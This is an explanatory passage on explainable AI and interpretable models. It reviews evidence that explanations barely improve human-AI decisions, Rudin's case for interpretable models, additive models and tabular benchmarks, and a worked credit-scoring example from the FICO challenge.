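Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that explanations have a small effect on average, though results differ widely between studies. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined experiments with 7,706 participants that compared AI advice with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, where the standard deviation between participants was about six percentage points, that would be a gain of about half a percentage point.

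Even this estimate may be too high, because Haag found an effect of 0.05, which was not significant, in the studies with the lowest risk of bias and 0.28 in those with the highest. People with explained AI advice did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no AI, so most of the benefit seems to come from the predictions themselves.

Medical results are similarly mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, includes 13 studies of whether explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw saliency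 maps, but the second increase was not significant.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a more encouraging result. The 76 dermatologists in the study averaged 79.9% accuracy when they saw only the AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw its explanations, a significant difference. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

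*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and that explanations made no significant difference. The analysis covered 370 results from 106 experiments, by MIT Sloan's count. One possible reason for the weak results is that most experiments give people little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

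Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 had conditions in which participants were told the correct answers during the task. When people had explanations but no such feedback, people working with the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. When they had both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above, though the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero.

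No study in that analysis compared people with and without feedback in the same experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Bansal and colleagues gave people reading reviews feedback after every answer. With the model's help, these people did better than either they or the model did alone, whether or not they saw explanations. Even if Berger and colleagues are right, loan officers would benefit less than people who learn the outcome at once, because defaults come to light slowly.

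### Why the results differ

Tasks differ in how much people miss on their own. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data on fake hotel reviews, which people without explanations judged barely better than chance. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's predictions raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. On Bansal and colleagues' reviews, which people could already judge well, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. These results fit the idea that explanations help people use information they were missing.

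But in the hotel study, highlighting words at random also raised accuracy, by 7 points. Random highlights couldn't have shown people which words mattered, so at least part of the benefit must have come from something else, such as closer reading or more willingness to accept that a review was fake. An experiment without a sham explanation like this can't separate these effects from the value of the explanation's content.

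Explanations can also make people rely too much on an AI. Anything that makes people agree more often with an AI that is usually right will tend to raise their overall accuracy, but it will do harm in the cases where the AI is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the study included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. It couldn't have detected over-reliance, because a participant who agreed with everything would have scored perfectly.

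More persuasive explanations don't solve this problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 participants who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among those who also saw neutral explanations, and lower among those who saw explanations designed to persuade.

One way to reduce over-reliance is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer and then combine the two judgements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares such a method with AI advice that comes with explanations, using 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people, and finds the method more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. The method did worse on the fake hotel reviews, where people's own judgements were little better than guesses.

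Users also need something to check an explanation against. If a credit model's explanation lists two late payments, a loan officer can look for them in the file. If it also gives 2.5 points as the amount they raised the risk, she can't tell whether that number is reasonable. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have argued that explanations help with decisions only when people can use them to verify the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues disagree, because information can also help people decide when to rely on their own knowledge. For example, a warning that the model is often wrong about self-employed applicants could prompt an officer to check those files more carefully, even though it wouldn't verify any single prediction.

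An explanation that people can think through may help even when the AI is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* reports cases in which laypeople reading radiology reports had been wrong, the AI was also wrong, and the explanation of its answer led them to the right one. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, by contrast, AI support had little effect on the accuracy of clinicians diagnosing genetic conditions from photographs, who found it most useful when it agreed with their own reasoning. When a clinician and the model make the same mistake, their agreement reassures the clinician without correcting the mistake.

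### Whether approximate explanations are good enough

Some defenders of post hoc explanations think critics ask too much of them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, argues that explanations can be useful even if they only approximate a black-box model. According to the article, they can improve users' working knowledge of the model, make clinicians and AI more accurate as a team, and help clinicians justify decisions they make with AI.

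The experiments support one of the article's claims, that approximation doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to accuracy. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people the model's exact formula made them worse at correcting large mistakes. The experiments also cast doubt on the value of working knowledge, because people who could predict the model's outputs better didn't make better decisions.

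Explanations make some teams' decisions more accurate, including the dermatologists'. But Haag's results give a hospital little reason to expect a benefit from explanations in general, and the results of Jabbour and colleagues give it a strong reason not to rely on heatmaps to protect against a biased model. To find out whether explanations help, the hospital would need to test its own clinicians on cases that include the model's mistakes.

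None of these experiments measured whether explanations help clinicians justify their decisions. Explanations could do this even if they don't make the decisions more accurate, but only if they faithfully describe how the model reached its prediction. A doctor who tells a patient that the model found signs of pneumonia in the lungs, when it had responded to thin bones, has given a false justification.

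### Finding faults before a model is used

The apartment experiments also show developers using their understanding of a model successfully. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the formula that their model would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they chose an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The same formula distracted participants, but they were trying to price an apartment, while the researchers were looking for a weakness in the model.

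Researchers have found faults in more complex models too. Grote describes a 2021 study in which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks were highly accurate, but many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Such discoveries show that developers can find faults by examining a model, but they don't show how often developers miss them. To measure that, researchers have to plant a fault and see whether an explanation method reveals it.

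In a small test of this kind, Guo and colleagues trained two neural networks on online comments, but included toxic comments in only one network's training data. An auditor then judged whether a network had been trained on toxic comments, using a list of the internal features that most affected that network's output. Lists of one or two features didn't improve the auditor's accuracy, and a list of five improved it by 4 percentage points. Yet Guo and colleagues calculated that three features contained nearly all the information the auditor needed, so the auditor was failing to use most of the information it had.

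This is weak evidence about human developers, because the auditor was a language model standing in for a person. The auditor also knew which fault to look for, whereas a developer usually has to think of the fault first. Jabbour and colleagues also planted faults, but tested whether clinicians could cope with them one patient at a time. A developer could have compared heatmaps from hundreds of patients and might have noticed that they kept highlighting bone in the oldest.

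Some explanation methods may be unable to reveal a model's faults. Grote cites a 2018 study in which Adebayo and colleagues ran sanity checks on saliency maps. In one check, they replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, and some methods still produced much the same map. Randomizing the weights erases everything the network learned, so a map that hardly changes can't be good evidence of that learning.

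Developers can use imperfect explanations because they can test them. If a heatmap suggests that a model is using age as a shortcut, they can compare its predictions for older and younger patients whose lungs look alike. If the heatmap was misleading, they have lost a few hours. A clinician who has to treat a patient can't run that test, so a misleading heatmap may lead to the wrong treatment.

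## Choosing a model and a method once the purpose is known

Adding explanations to a black box seldom makes its users much more accurate, so a bank or hospital that wants to understand a model's reasoning might choose one that people can follow from the start. That model could be less accurate than a black box. How much less depends on the data and on how hard someone looks for a good interpretable model.

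### The price of understanding

Let F be the set of all models an analyst could use, and let I be the ones in F that people can follow. Someone who wants only correct predictions looks for the model in F with the lowest expected loss R(f), the average cost per case. Someone who also needs to understand the model looks for the one in I with the lowest expected loss. The price of understanding is the difference:

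price = (lowest R(f) for any f in I) − (lowest R(f) for any f in F)

Every model in I is also in F, so the best model in I can match the best in F but never beat it. In practice, the comparison needs a margin. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, counts a model as accurate if its loss is within some small ε of the lowest, so a trade-off arises only when no accurate model is interpretable. Suppose a black box costs a bank $50 per application in bad loans and lost business, and the best interpretable model costs $50.40. The bank faces no trade-off if it ignores differences of less than a dollar. If it counts every cent, it does face one, because using the interpretable model costs an extra $4,000 for every 10,000 applications.

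Nobody can search every possible model, so analysts compare the best ones they have found. Rudin warns that good interpretable models are often harder to find. Older methods for building decision trees pick one question at a time and may end up with 200 conditions where five would do. A tree like that can make the price look higher than it is. Her alternative is to search for the set of rules that minimises

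(share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, the method adds a rule only if that rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) replace the number of rules with a more general term, I, which can include whatever makes a model easier to understand in a given field. For example, a lender might require that predicted risk never falls as late payments rise. The choice of I therefore depends on who has to understand the model and for what purpose.

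### Additive models with pairwise terms

For data in tables, one of the most accurate kinds of interpretable model is an additive model with terms for single features and for pairs:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a loan is the probability of default, and g converts it to a scale on which contributions add up. For yes–no outcomes, g is usually the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A bank's model might start at b₀ = −3, which corresponds to a 4.7% risk of default. If an applicant's two late payments add 0.5, her debts of $9,000 add 0.2 and the combination of the two adds 0.1, her total is −2.2, or a 10% risk. An additive model gives the joint effect of debts and late payments its own term, whereas the formula in the earlier SHAP example split that effect between the two features.

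A popular version, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), learns these terms a little at a time. It fits a tiny decision tree to the remaining errors, using only the first feature, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the prediction. It repeats this step for each feature in turn, cycling through all the features thousands of times. Adding up the tiny trees for one feature gives a single curve. The procedure then looks for the pairs of features that would most reduce the remaining errors and fits those in the same way.

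An analyst reads the result as a set of pictures, with a curve for each feature and a coloured grid for each pair. A model with 20 features and 10 pairs has 30 pictures, which together with the starting value make up the whole computation. If a data-entry error makes the curve for debts dip at exactly $10,000, she can redraw that part without touching the other curves. But the procedure fitted the other curves alongside the faulty one, so they may still contain part of the fault. She has to check the model's ranking and calibration again after every edit.

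An additive model's plots can still be hard to understand. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that the grids for pairs of features are often so irregular that nobody can compare them with what experts know. Koike therefore restricts each pair to a single smooth hump. On six benchmarks, the restricted models were about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs. Including more humps made the models more accurate but gave people more to inspect.

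Additive models also miss effects that depend on three or more features at once. For example, if a machine fails whenever an odd number of its three switches are on, knowing the positions of only one or two switches doesn't help predict failure. An additive model with pairwise terms therefore does no better than chance, while a small decision tree could get every case right. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy where such effects dominate but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly with small datasets.

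### Rudin's case that the price is often zero

Rudin argues that when data are structured and have meaningful features, complex models are often no more accurate than much simpler ones. Many people assume that a more accurate model must be harder to understand, and a well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. Rudin points out that the chart is not based on data.

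Her main example is COMPAS, the proprietary recidivism model, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. A list of three rules that a computer learned from records in Broward County, Florida, does about as well there. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. The short list is also easier to use correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

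This is strong evidence that COMPAS is needlessly complicated, but weaker evidence about black boxes in general. As Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't show that a three-rule list can match the best model a computer could learn. In a credit-scoring contest, which is a closer test, an additive model did as well as the black boxes.

Rudin also argues that understanding can raise accuracy over the course of a project. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team made much larger gains by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. One could still fit a black box to the corrected data at the end, so the example supports using interpretable models during development more than afterwards.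 In that project, though, the most accurate models the team found were simple.

She suggests that the law could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Regulators could then see an estimate of how much accuracy, if any, would be lost by using an interpretable model, instead of having to assume it.

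### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin uses the Rashomon set to explain why a simple model can predict as well as a complex one. The set contains all the models of a given kind that predict about equally well on the same data. Breiman used the name, which comes from a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Because data are finite, the set is often large. Rudin argues that a large and varied set probably includes a simple model.

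In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), Semenova, Rudin and Parr use the Rashomon ratio, the share of models in a class that are accurate. Suppose 5% of the models in a large class are accurate, and 100 models in the class are simple. If the simple models are like a random sample of the class, the chance that at least one is accurate is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If only one model in 10,000 is accurate, the chance is about 1%.

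The argument therefore holds only if the ratio is large and simple models are spread widely enough through the class. The second condition fails for the machine with three switches. Every additive model with pairwise terms misses the same pattern, so having more of them doesn't help.

Semenova and colleagues found in their experiments that when the Rashomon set was large, most machine-learning methods performed similarly and accurate simple models existed. They suggest that an analyst first run several standard methods, which is easy. If these all perform about equally well on new data, a large Rashomon set may be the reason, and it is worth the effort of looking for a simple model. Similar performance doesn't prove that one exists, because it could have other causes.

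### Recent results on tables of data

The largest benchmarks now allow a direct check on Rudin's claim. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets, kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks, and compared 16 kinds of model on them. The results below are for tuned models, and each result combines the predictions of several versions of the model. The score is AUC for the first three datasets, where higher is better, and the typical size of an error for the last two, where lower is better.

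| Task | Linear model | Additive model (EBM) | Best single kind of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| German credit risk | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Customers leaving a company | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.931 |
| Strength of concrete (megapascals) | 8.15 | 4.37 | 4.12 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section (decibels) | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.07 |

For credit card default, the additive model is almost as accurate as the best model. Out of 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, the additive model ranks 216 in the wrong order and the best model 212. For the wing section, the additive model's typical error is 80% larger than the best model's, probably because the noise depends on how several physical quantities combine. A plain linear model would lose much more accuracy in most of these tasks, so Rudin's claim holds up better for additive models than for the simplest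 ones.

Erickson and colleagues also rank the models with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. The linear model was rated 919, the additive model 1292, and the top model, a neural network, 1569. At those ratings, the network should beat the additive model on about five datasets in six. But Elo doesn't measure the size of a win, so the credit card result counts as much as the wing section result. The ratings also slightly overstate how well interpretable models perform, since the additive model's rating comes from a combination of several such models, which is harder to interpret than one.

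No single interpretable method is best for every dataset. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting quantities. For yes–no outcomes, as in lending, the methods had no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics didn't predict which would do best. *XNNTab* (2025) illustrates how much the choice can matter. On one dataset, logistic regression had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.701, close to the 0.716 of a black box made of many trees. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and the black box 0.974, while a single decision tree reached 0.932. An analyst who tried only logistic regression on the second dataset would have greatly overestimated how much accuracy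 is lost by using an interpretable model.

The best black boxes have improved considerably since 2025. The most prominent is TabPFN, which uses the same type of neural network as language models, a transformer. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) explains that TabPFN is trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. A bank can then give it old loans and a new application and get a prediction without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the September 2026 version has an Elo rating of 1866 on the TabArena datasets, against 1404 for tuned LightGBM, a leading method that combines many trees. With that gap, TabPFN-3.5 should beat LightGBM about 93% of the time.

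The 2026 comparison includes no additive model, and its ratings aren't on the same scale as those from 2025. But both comparisons include LightGBM, which was already well ahead of the additive model in 2025. That year, the best model for each dataset had an error 8.3% lower than LightGBM's on average. In 2026 the figure was 16.4%. As Prior Labs notes, tiny improvements look large in percentage terms on datasets that models have almost solved, which may explain part of the increase. Even so, choosing a model that people can understand probably means giving up more accuracy on many tables than it did in 2025. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that neural networks generally had no advantage on such data, but that is now out of date.

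Pretrained models are not always the most accurate. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares an earlier version, TabPFN-3, with the tree-based method XGBoost on medical data. TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC for diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) but a lower one on MIMIC, a set of intensive-care records (0.792 against 0.819). Prior Labs also tested TabPFN-3.5 on harder tasks, such as predicting for a hospital absent from the training data or for later dates. It came first overall, but tuned combinations of ordinary neural networks did better on unseen hospitals, later dates and very large tables. A hospital choosing a model for a new site would need a test on unseen hospitals, since the TabArena datasets are split at random into training and test data.

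A black-box model can also help build a better interpretable model. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses pretrained models to choose which pairwise feature interactions an additive model should include.

### Images and text

Interpretable models lose much more accuracy on images and text, because single pixels and words mean little on their own. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 features and 1.26 billion pairs of features, and moving the camera slightly changes the value of nearly every pixel. Nobody could read an additive model of the pixels, and it would also predict badly.

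Rudin proposes building networks that people can partly follow. She and her collaborators developed one kind that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It might find that the head and throat each resemble a typical sparrow's, then add up the weighted similarities. These comparisons are part of the network's own computation, unlike a post hoc heatmap. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on.

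People can follow only the last steps of the image network's computation. They can see that it rated two throats as similar, but not how it measured the similarity. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, observe that this changes the meaning of "interpretable", which now means that the computation uses knowledge from the field rather than that it is simple. Partial understanding of an image network may therefore require giving up very little accuracy, while a model simple enough to follow from the pixels onwards would be much less accurate.

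### Whether facts can settle the trade-off

When making a model interpretable reduces its accuracy, someone has to decide whether to accept the loss. Many philosophers think this requires a moral or social judgement. They start from the argument from inductive risk, according to which evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so people who accept one have to consider how bad it would be to be wrong. Justin Biddle extends the argument to models that predict reoffending. He argues that developers must balance accuracy against interpretability, and that the balance they choose favours some people's interests over others'.

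Grote and Buchholz reply that facts about the task can sometimes settle the matter. On their account, a real trade-off has to meet two conditions:

- **Conflict:** nobody can have both things in full.
- **Hard choice:** each option is better in some respect, but neither is better in every respect that matters.

The first condition fails when an interpretable model is as accurate as any other, as Grote and Buchholz think the three-rule list is. The second fails when the purpose clearly favours one aim. Their example is AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists treat its predictions as hypotheses and check them by experiment. Since biologists are far from understanding how proteins fold, they should for now use whichever model predicts best. Grote and Buchholz add that a trade-off may disappear with time, if researchers learn which parts of a complex model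 matter and build a simpler one from them.

They claim this only for tasks with a well-specified setting and purpose, so much still depends on value judgements. Measuring how much worse an interpretable model predicts requires a loss function, and the hospital in the earlier example had to decide that sending home a patient who needs a bed is 50 times as bad as a needless admission. Choosing ε and choosing the purpose involve similar judgements. If a bank's interpretable model misjudges 310 applicants in 10,000 and its black box misjudges 300, the bank cannot determine from more data whether giving every refused applicant reasons they can contest justifies ten extra mistakes.

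Facts settle the choice when an interpretable model predicts almost as well under any reasonable weighting of errors, or when everyone agrees that only prediction matters. Otherwise the choice requires a value judgement, which people make differently in different fields. In Fazelpour's two examples, Babic and co-authors would accept a less accurate model for allocating scarce resources, because fair procedure matters there, while London puts accuracy first in medicine.

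Fazelpour objects that both treat the model's accuracy as if it were the accuracy of the final decision. Suppose a black box is right for 90 patients in 100 and an interpretable model for 88. If doctors can correct four of the interpretable model's mistakes but only one of the black box's, without spoiling any correct answers, they reach 92 with the interpretable model and 91 with the black box. This could happen, but the experiments with apartment prices give little reason to expect it, so a hospital would have to measure how accurate its doctors' decisions are with each model.

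### Matching the choice to the purpose

The table sets out a reasonable starting point for each purpose.

| Purpose | Kind of model | Explanation method | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | The most accurate available, black box or not | None | Loss, ranking and calibration on new cases from the place of use; a trial if decisions are meant to change outcomes |
| Finding faults | An additive model or small tree, for use or as a check on a black box's data | The model's own curves or rules; for a black box, heatmaps and feature shares as leads | A test of each suspected fault; success at revealing planted faults |
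| Giving reasons to the person affected | An interpretable model, unless its price is too high | The terms that decided this case; changes that would reverse the decision | Checks that the reasons match the computation and that the changes work |
| Learning about the world | A causal model, with any accurate predictor as a tool | An estimated effect and the assumptions behind it | An experiment, or a comparison that accounts for other causes |

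If an organisation wants only predictions, it does not need an explanation. Rudin and colleagues accept this for low-stakes uses such as advertising, and for work that people can check afterwards, such as outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan. Fitting an additive model for comparison is still worthwhile. If it predicts equally well, the organisation can also understand how its predictions are made, which it may need to do later when conditions change.

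An additive model can help find faults even if a hospital ends up using a different model. Its curves can expose strange patterns in the data, such as very ill patients who look safe because of the treatment they received, and a black box trained on the same records may well have learned the same patterns. But the curves can't expose a fault that only the black box has. To find such faults, developers need to examine the black box itself and test whatever its heatmaps or feature shares suggest. If a method can't reveal faults planted on purpose, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that there are none.

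A refused applicant needs a true account of her own case, but she doesn't need to see the whole model. If the bank uses an additive model, the terms show that her late payments added 0.5, her debts 0.2 and the combination 0.1. A bank with a black box can still run altered copies of her file to find the smallest change that would have led to acceptance. Rudin points out that the smallest change differs from person to person. Paying off $1,000 may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another, so the bank should offer several changes and check each of them. Such a list helps the applicant plan, but it doesn't help her challenge the decision. If she also has a right to dispute the bank's reasons, the case for accepting a small loss of accuracy to get an interpretable model is much stronger.

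A readable model is not enough for learning about the world, because the association it shows can be one that isn't causal. Suppose 200 of a bank's 1,000 borrowers lose their jobs. Of these, 80% pay late and 50% default. Of the other 800, 10% pay late and 5% default. Within each group, people who pay late are just as likely to default as people who pay on time. If the bank has no record of job losses, an accurate model will show that 35% of late payers default, compared with only 7% of the rest. That rule is easy to read and correct as a prediction, but if the bank sent reminders that got everyone to pay on time, the same number of people would default.

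In Pearl's standard notation, the model estimates E[y | x], the average outcome among people who happen to have the value x. The bank wants to know E[y | do(x)], the average outcome if someone gave everyone that value. If the bank later obtained records of job losses, it could compare late and punctual payers separately among people who had lost their jobs and people who had not. It would find no difference within either group, but this method works only if no other cause is missing from the records.

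The models in a Rashomon set predict equally well but may rely on different features, as Breiman's two models of hepatitis did, so reading one of them can't show which features matter in the world. An accurate black box may still help researchers choose what to investigate, as AlphaFold does for biologists. To find out whether late payments cause defaults, the bank could send reminders to a random half of its borrowers and see whether fewer people default in that half than in the other.

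## Credit scoring: one lender, three purposes

A bank can study loan defaults for three purposes, which call for different models and evidence. Its finance department wants to know how much next year's defaults will cost. Its loan officers decide on individual applications, and the law requires the bank to give reasons to the people it refuses. Its managers want to reduce defaults, so they want to know what makes borrowers stop paying.

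### Forecasting losses on all loans

To forecast its losses, the bank multiplies the predicted risk of each loan by what it would lose if that loan defaulted, then adds up the results. With 10,000 loans, an average risk of 4% and a loss of $5,000 per default, it should expect 400 defaults and a loss of $2 million. It doesn't have to explain this figure to borrowers, so it can use whichever model forecasts best. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) similarly contrasts lending decisions, which require transparency, with marketing and trading, where firms can act without giving reasons.

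The forecast of total losses depends on calibration and hardly at all on ranking. A model that gave every borrower a 4% risk would have an AUC of 0.5 but still get the total right. A model with an AUC of 0.80 that overestimated every risk by a quarter would forecast a loss of $2.5 million instead of $2 million.

If borrowers defaulted independently, the number of defaults would fall between about 360 and 440 in 95% of years. But a recession affects many borrowers at once, so a model can do well in ordinary years and be far off in a recession. The bank therefore needs to test the model on years after those in the training data, preferably including a recession.

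### The FICO challenge

Refusing an individual is a different task because the bank has to explain its decision. In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), the credit-scoring company, challenged researchers to build an explainable model for this task. FICO supplied anonymised records of about 10,000 applications for home equity lines of credit, which let homeowners borrow as needed against the value of their house. Each record had 23 features from credit bureau files and a label showing whether the person fell at least 90 days behind on payments within 24 months of opening the account. FICO also wanted predicted risk only to rise, or only to fall, as certain features increased.

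Most entrants built a black-box model and then explained it. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes an entry by Rudin and other members of a team based mainly at Duke University. Every feature in the data already meant something to people, so the team expected an interpretable model to predict about as well as any other.

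They called their design a two-layer additive risk model. They sorted the 23 features into ten subscales, each with between one and four related features. For example, the "trade open time" subscale combines three measures of how long the applicant has had credit accounts, which the industry calls trades. Each subscale is a small additive model with its own estimate of the probability of default. The second layer combines the ten estimates:

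final risk = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

Here r₁ to r₁₀ are the subscales' probabilities, α₁ to α₁₀ are weights that can't be negative, and b is a constant. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the total into a probability. Each subscale also uses this function, so the final total is a sum over subscales rather than over single features.

Within a subscale, the model gives points for falling below thresholds. One feature is a risk estimate from an outside source, where higher is better. A person gets 0.782 points for an estimate below 64, 0.748 for one below 71, 0.595 for one below 76 and 0.768 for one below 81. Everyone with an estimate also loses 1.094 points. Someone with an estimate of 33 is below all four thresholds and gets 1.799 points in total. Someone with 75 is below only the last two and gets 0.269.

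The training procedure doesn't allow negative points for these thresholds, so a better estimate can never raise the predicted risk. Without this monotonic constraint, the model might rate one applicant as riskier than another only because she had a longer credit history. The bank would then struggle to give her a sensible reason for the refusal.

### From features to reasons

Chen and colleagues illustrate the model with an applicant they call Demo 1, who has a predicted risk of 95.2%. The two subscales that add most to the total are delinquency, with 1.973 points, and trade open time, with 1.947. From each of these, the team takes the two thresholds that contributed most:

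- The code for the worst delinquency in the last 12 months is 6 or less (lower codes count as worse).
- The share of accounts that were never delinquent is 95% or less.
- The average age of the accounts is 48 months or less.
- The average age of the accounts is 69 months or less.

These reasons are faithful because the model adds up these points. But the last two concern the same feature, and anyone who meets the 48-month condition also meets the 69-month one, so the applicant effectively gets three reasons.

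The full computation also shows how much the applicant's risk would fall if her points changed, which the list does not. Her risk of 95.2% corresponds to a total of 2.99. Delinquency and trade open time contribute 3.92, so the constant and the other eight subscales must add up to −0.93. If her delinquency points fell to zero, the total would be 1.01 and her risk would still be 73%. If both subscales fell to zero, her risk would be 28%.

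The team's software also gives each applicant a short rule that holds for every past case it covers. For example, the model predicts high risk for all 700 people in the data whose outside risk estimate is 63 or lower and who are using at least 73% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The team calls such a rule a "summary-explanation" because it doesn't describe the model's computation. A refused applicant can still learn from it that nobody in the data who met the same conditions got a better prediction.

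That assurance is worth little if the rule covers only a few people. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* reports that 4.7% of the shortest possible rules, which averaged 2.9 features, covered fewer than ten people. Allowing up to two more features reduced this to 0.2%.

The software also lists similar past applicants. In one example, the model had predicted default for the five most similar applicants, but one of them never fell 90 days behind.

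### How accurate the model was

The team compared its model with others on ten held-out portions of the data. Some of the other models used the original numbers, and some used yes-or-no features made from the team's thresholds.

| Model | Features | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | Thresholds | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| XGBoost (many trees) | Thresholds | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | Thresholds | 73.1% | 0.800 |
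| Logistic regression | Thresholds | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (many trees) | Original numbers | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Logistic regression | Original numbers | 69.9% | 0.771 |
| IBM's rules | Yes-or-no rules | 71.1% | 0.621 |

The two-layer model classified about six more applicants in 1,000 correctly than the best black boxes did. Its accuracy varied by about two percentage points between the ten tests, so the result is best treated as a tie. On these data, the bank would therefore lose no measurable accuracy by choosing a model whose reasoning it could follow.

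The features made more difference than the type of model. Switching from the original numbers to the thresholds raised XGBoost's accuracy by 2.3 points and logistic regression's by 3.2. However, the people who chose the thresholds also built the winning model in this table, and black-box specialists might have found features that suited their own models better.

IBM's team won the challenge with a short set of yes-or-no rules. According to FICO, the judges considered how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who couldn't see the model's prediction, and how long they took to read. Short rules have an advantage on those criteria, but they are less useful to a bank that wants to rank applicants or charge riskier ones more, because they don't give probabilities. The Duke team also objected that IBM's rules ignored most of an applicant's credit history.

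The AUC of 0.62 may make this weakness look worse than it is. If half the people in a sample default and a rule classifies 71% of each half correctly, its AUC is about 0.71, counting ties as half. So the lower figure must depend partly on how the Duke team turned IBM's rules into a ranking.

The sample is a bigger limitation. About half the people in it defaulted, because the records came from a group already screened as being at risk, and FICO didn't supply the screening rule. A bank where 4% of borrowers default therefore can't use the model's probabilities as they stand. If the only difference were that FICO had added extra defaulters at random, the bank could correct for it by subtracting ln 24, or 3.18, from every total. Demo 1's risk would drop from 95.2% to 45%. But the screening probably also depended on applicants' features, which would make this correction wrong.

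The tie might not hold among ordinary applicants either, but the TabArena results on credit card default give some reason to think the gap would be small. In those results, an additive model came within 0.004 of the best AUC.

### What a small gain in accuracy is worth

Suppose a black box does predict slightly better on the bank's own data, and using it cuts the default rate among 10,000 loans from 4.0% to 3.9%. The bank then has ten fewer defaults and, at a loss of $5,000 each, saves $50,000.

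Suppose the bank refused 4,000 other applicants, and its post hoc explanations gave a false main reason in 5% of those cases. It would have sent 200 people a false reason in order to save $50,000, or $250 per person. Dealing with one complaint could easily cost the bank more than that. Applicants who act on a false reason also lose something, and their loss won't appear in the bank's accounts.

If the black box instead cut the default rate to 3.5%, the bank would save $250,000, or $1,250 for each false reason. A more accurate model might also refuse fewer people who would have repaid. Before choosing the black box, the bank should estimate how much accuracy it would gain and check the explanations against the model to estimate how often they are wrong.

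### Refusal notices in the United States

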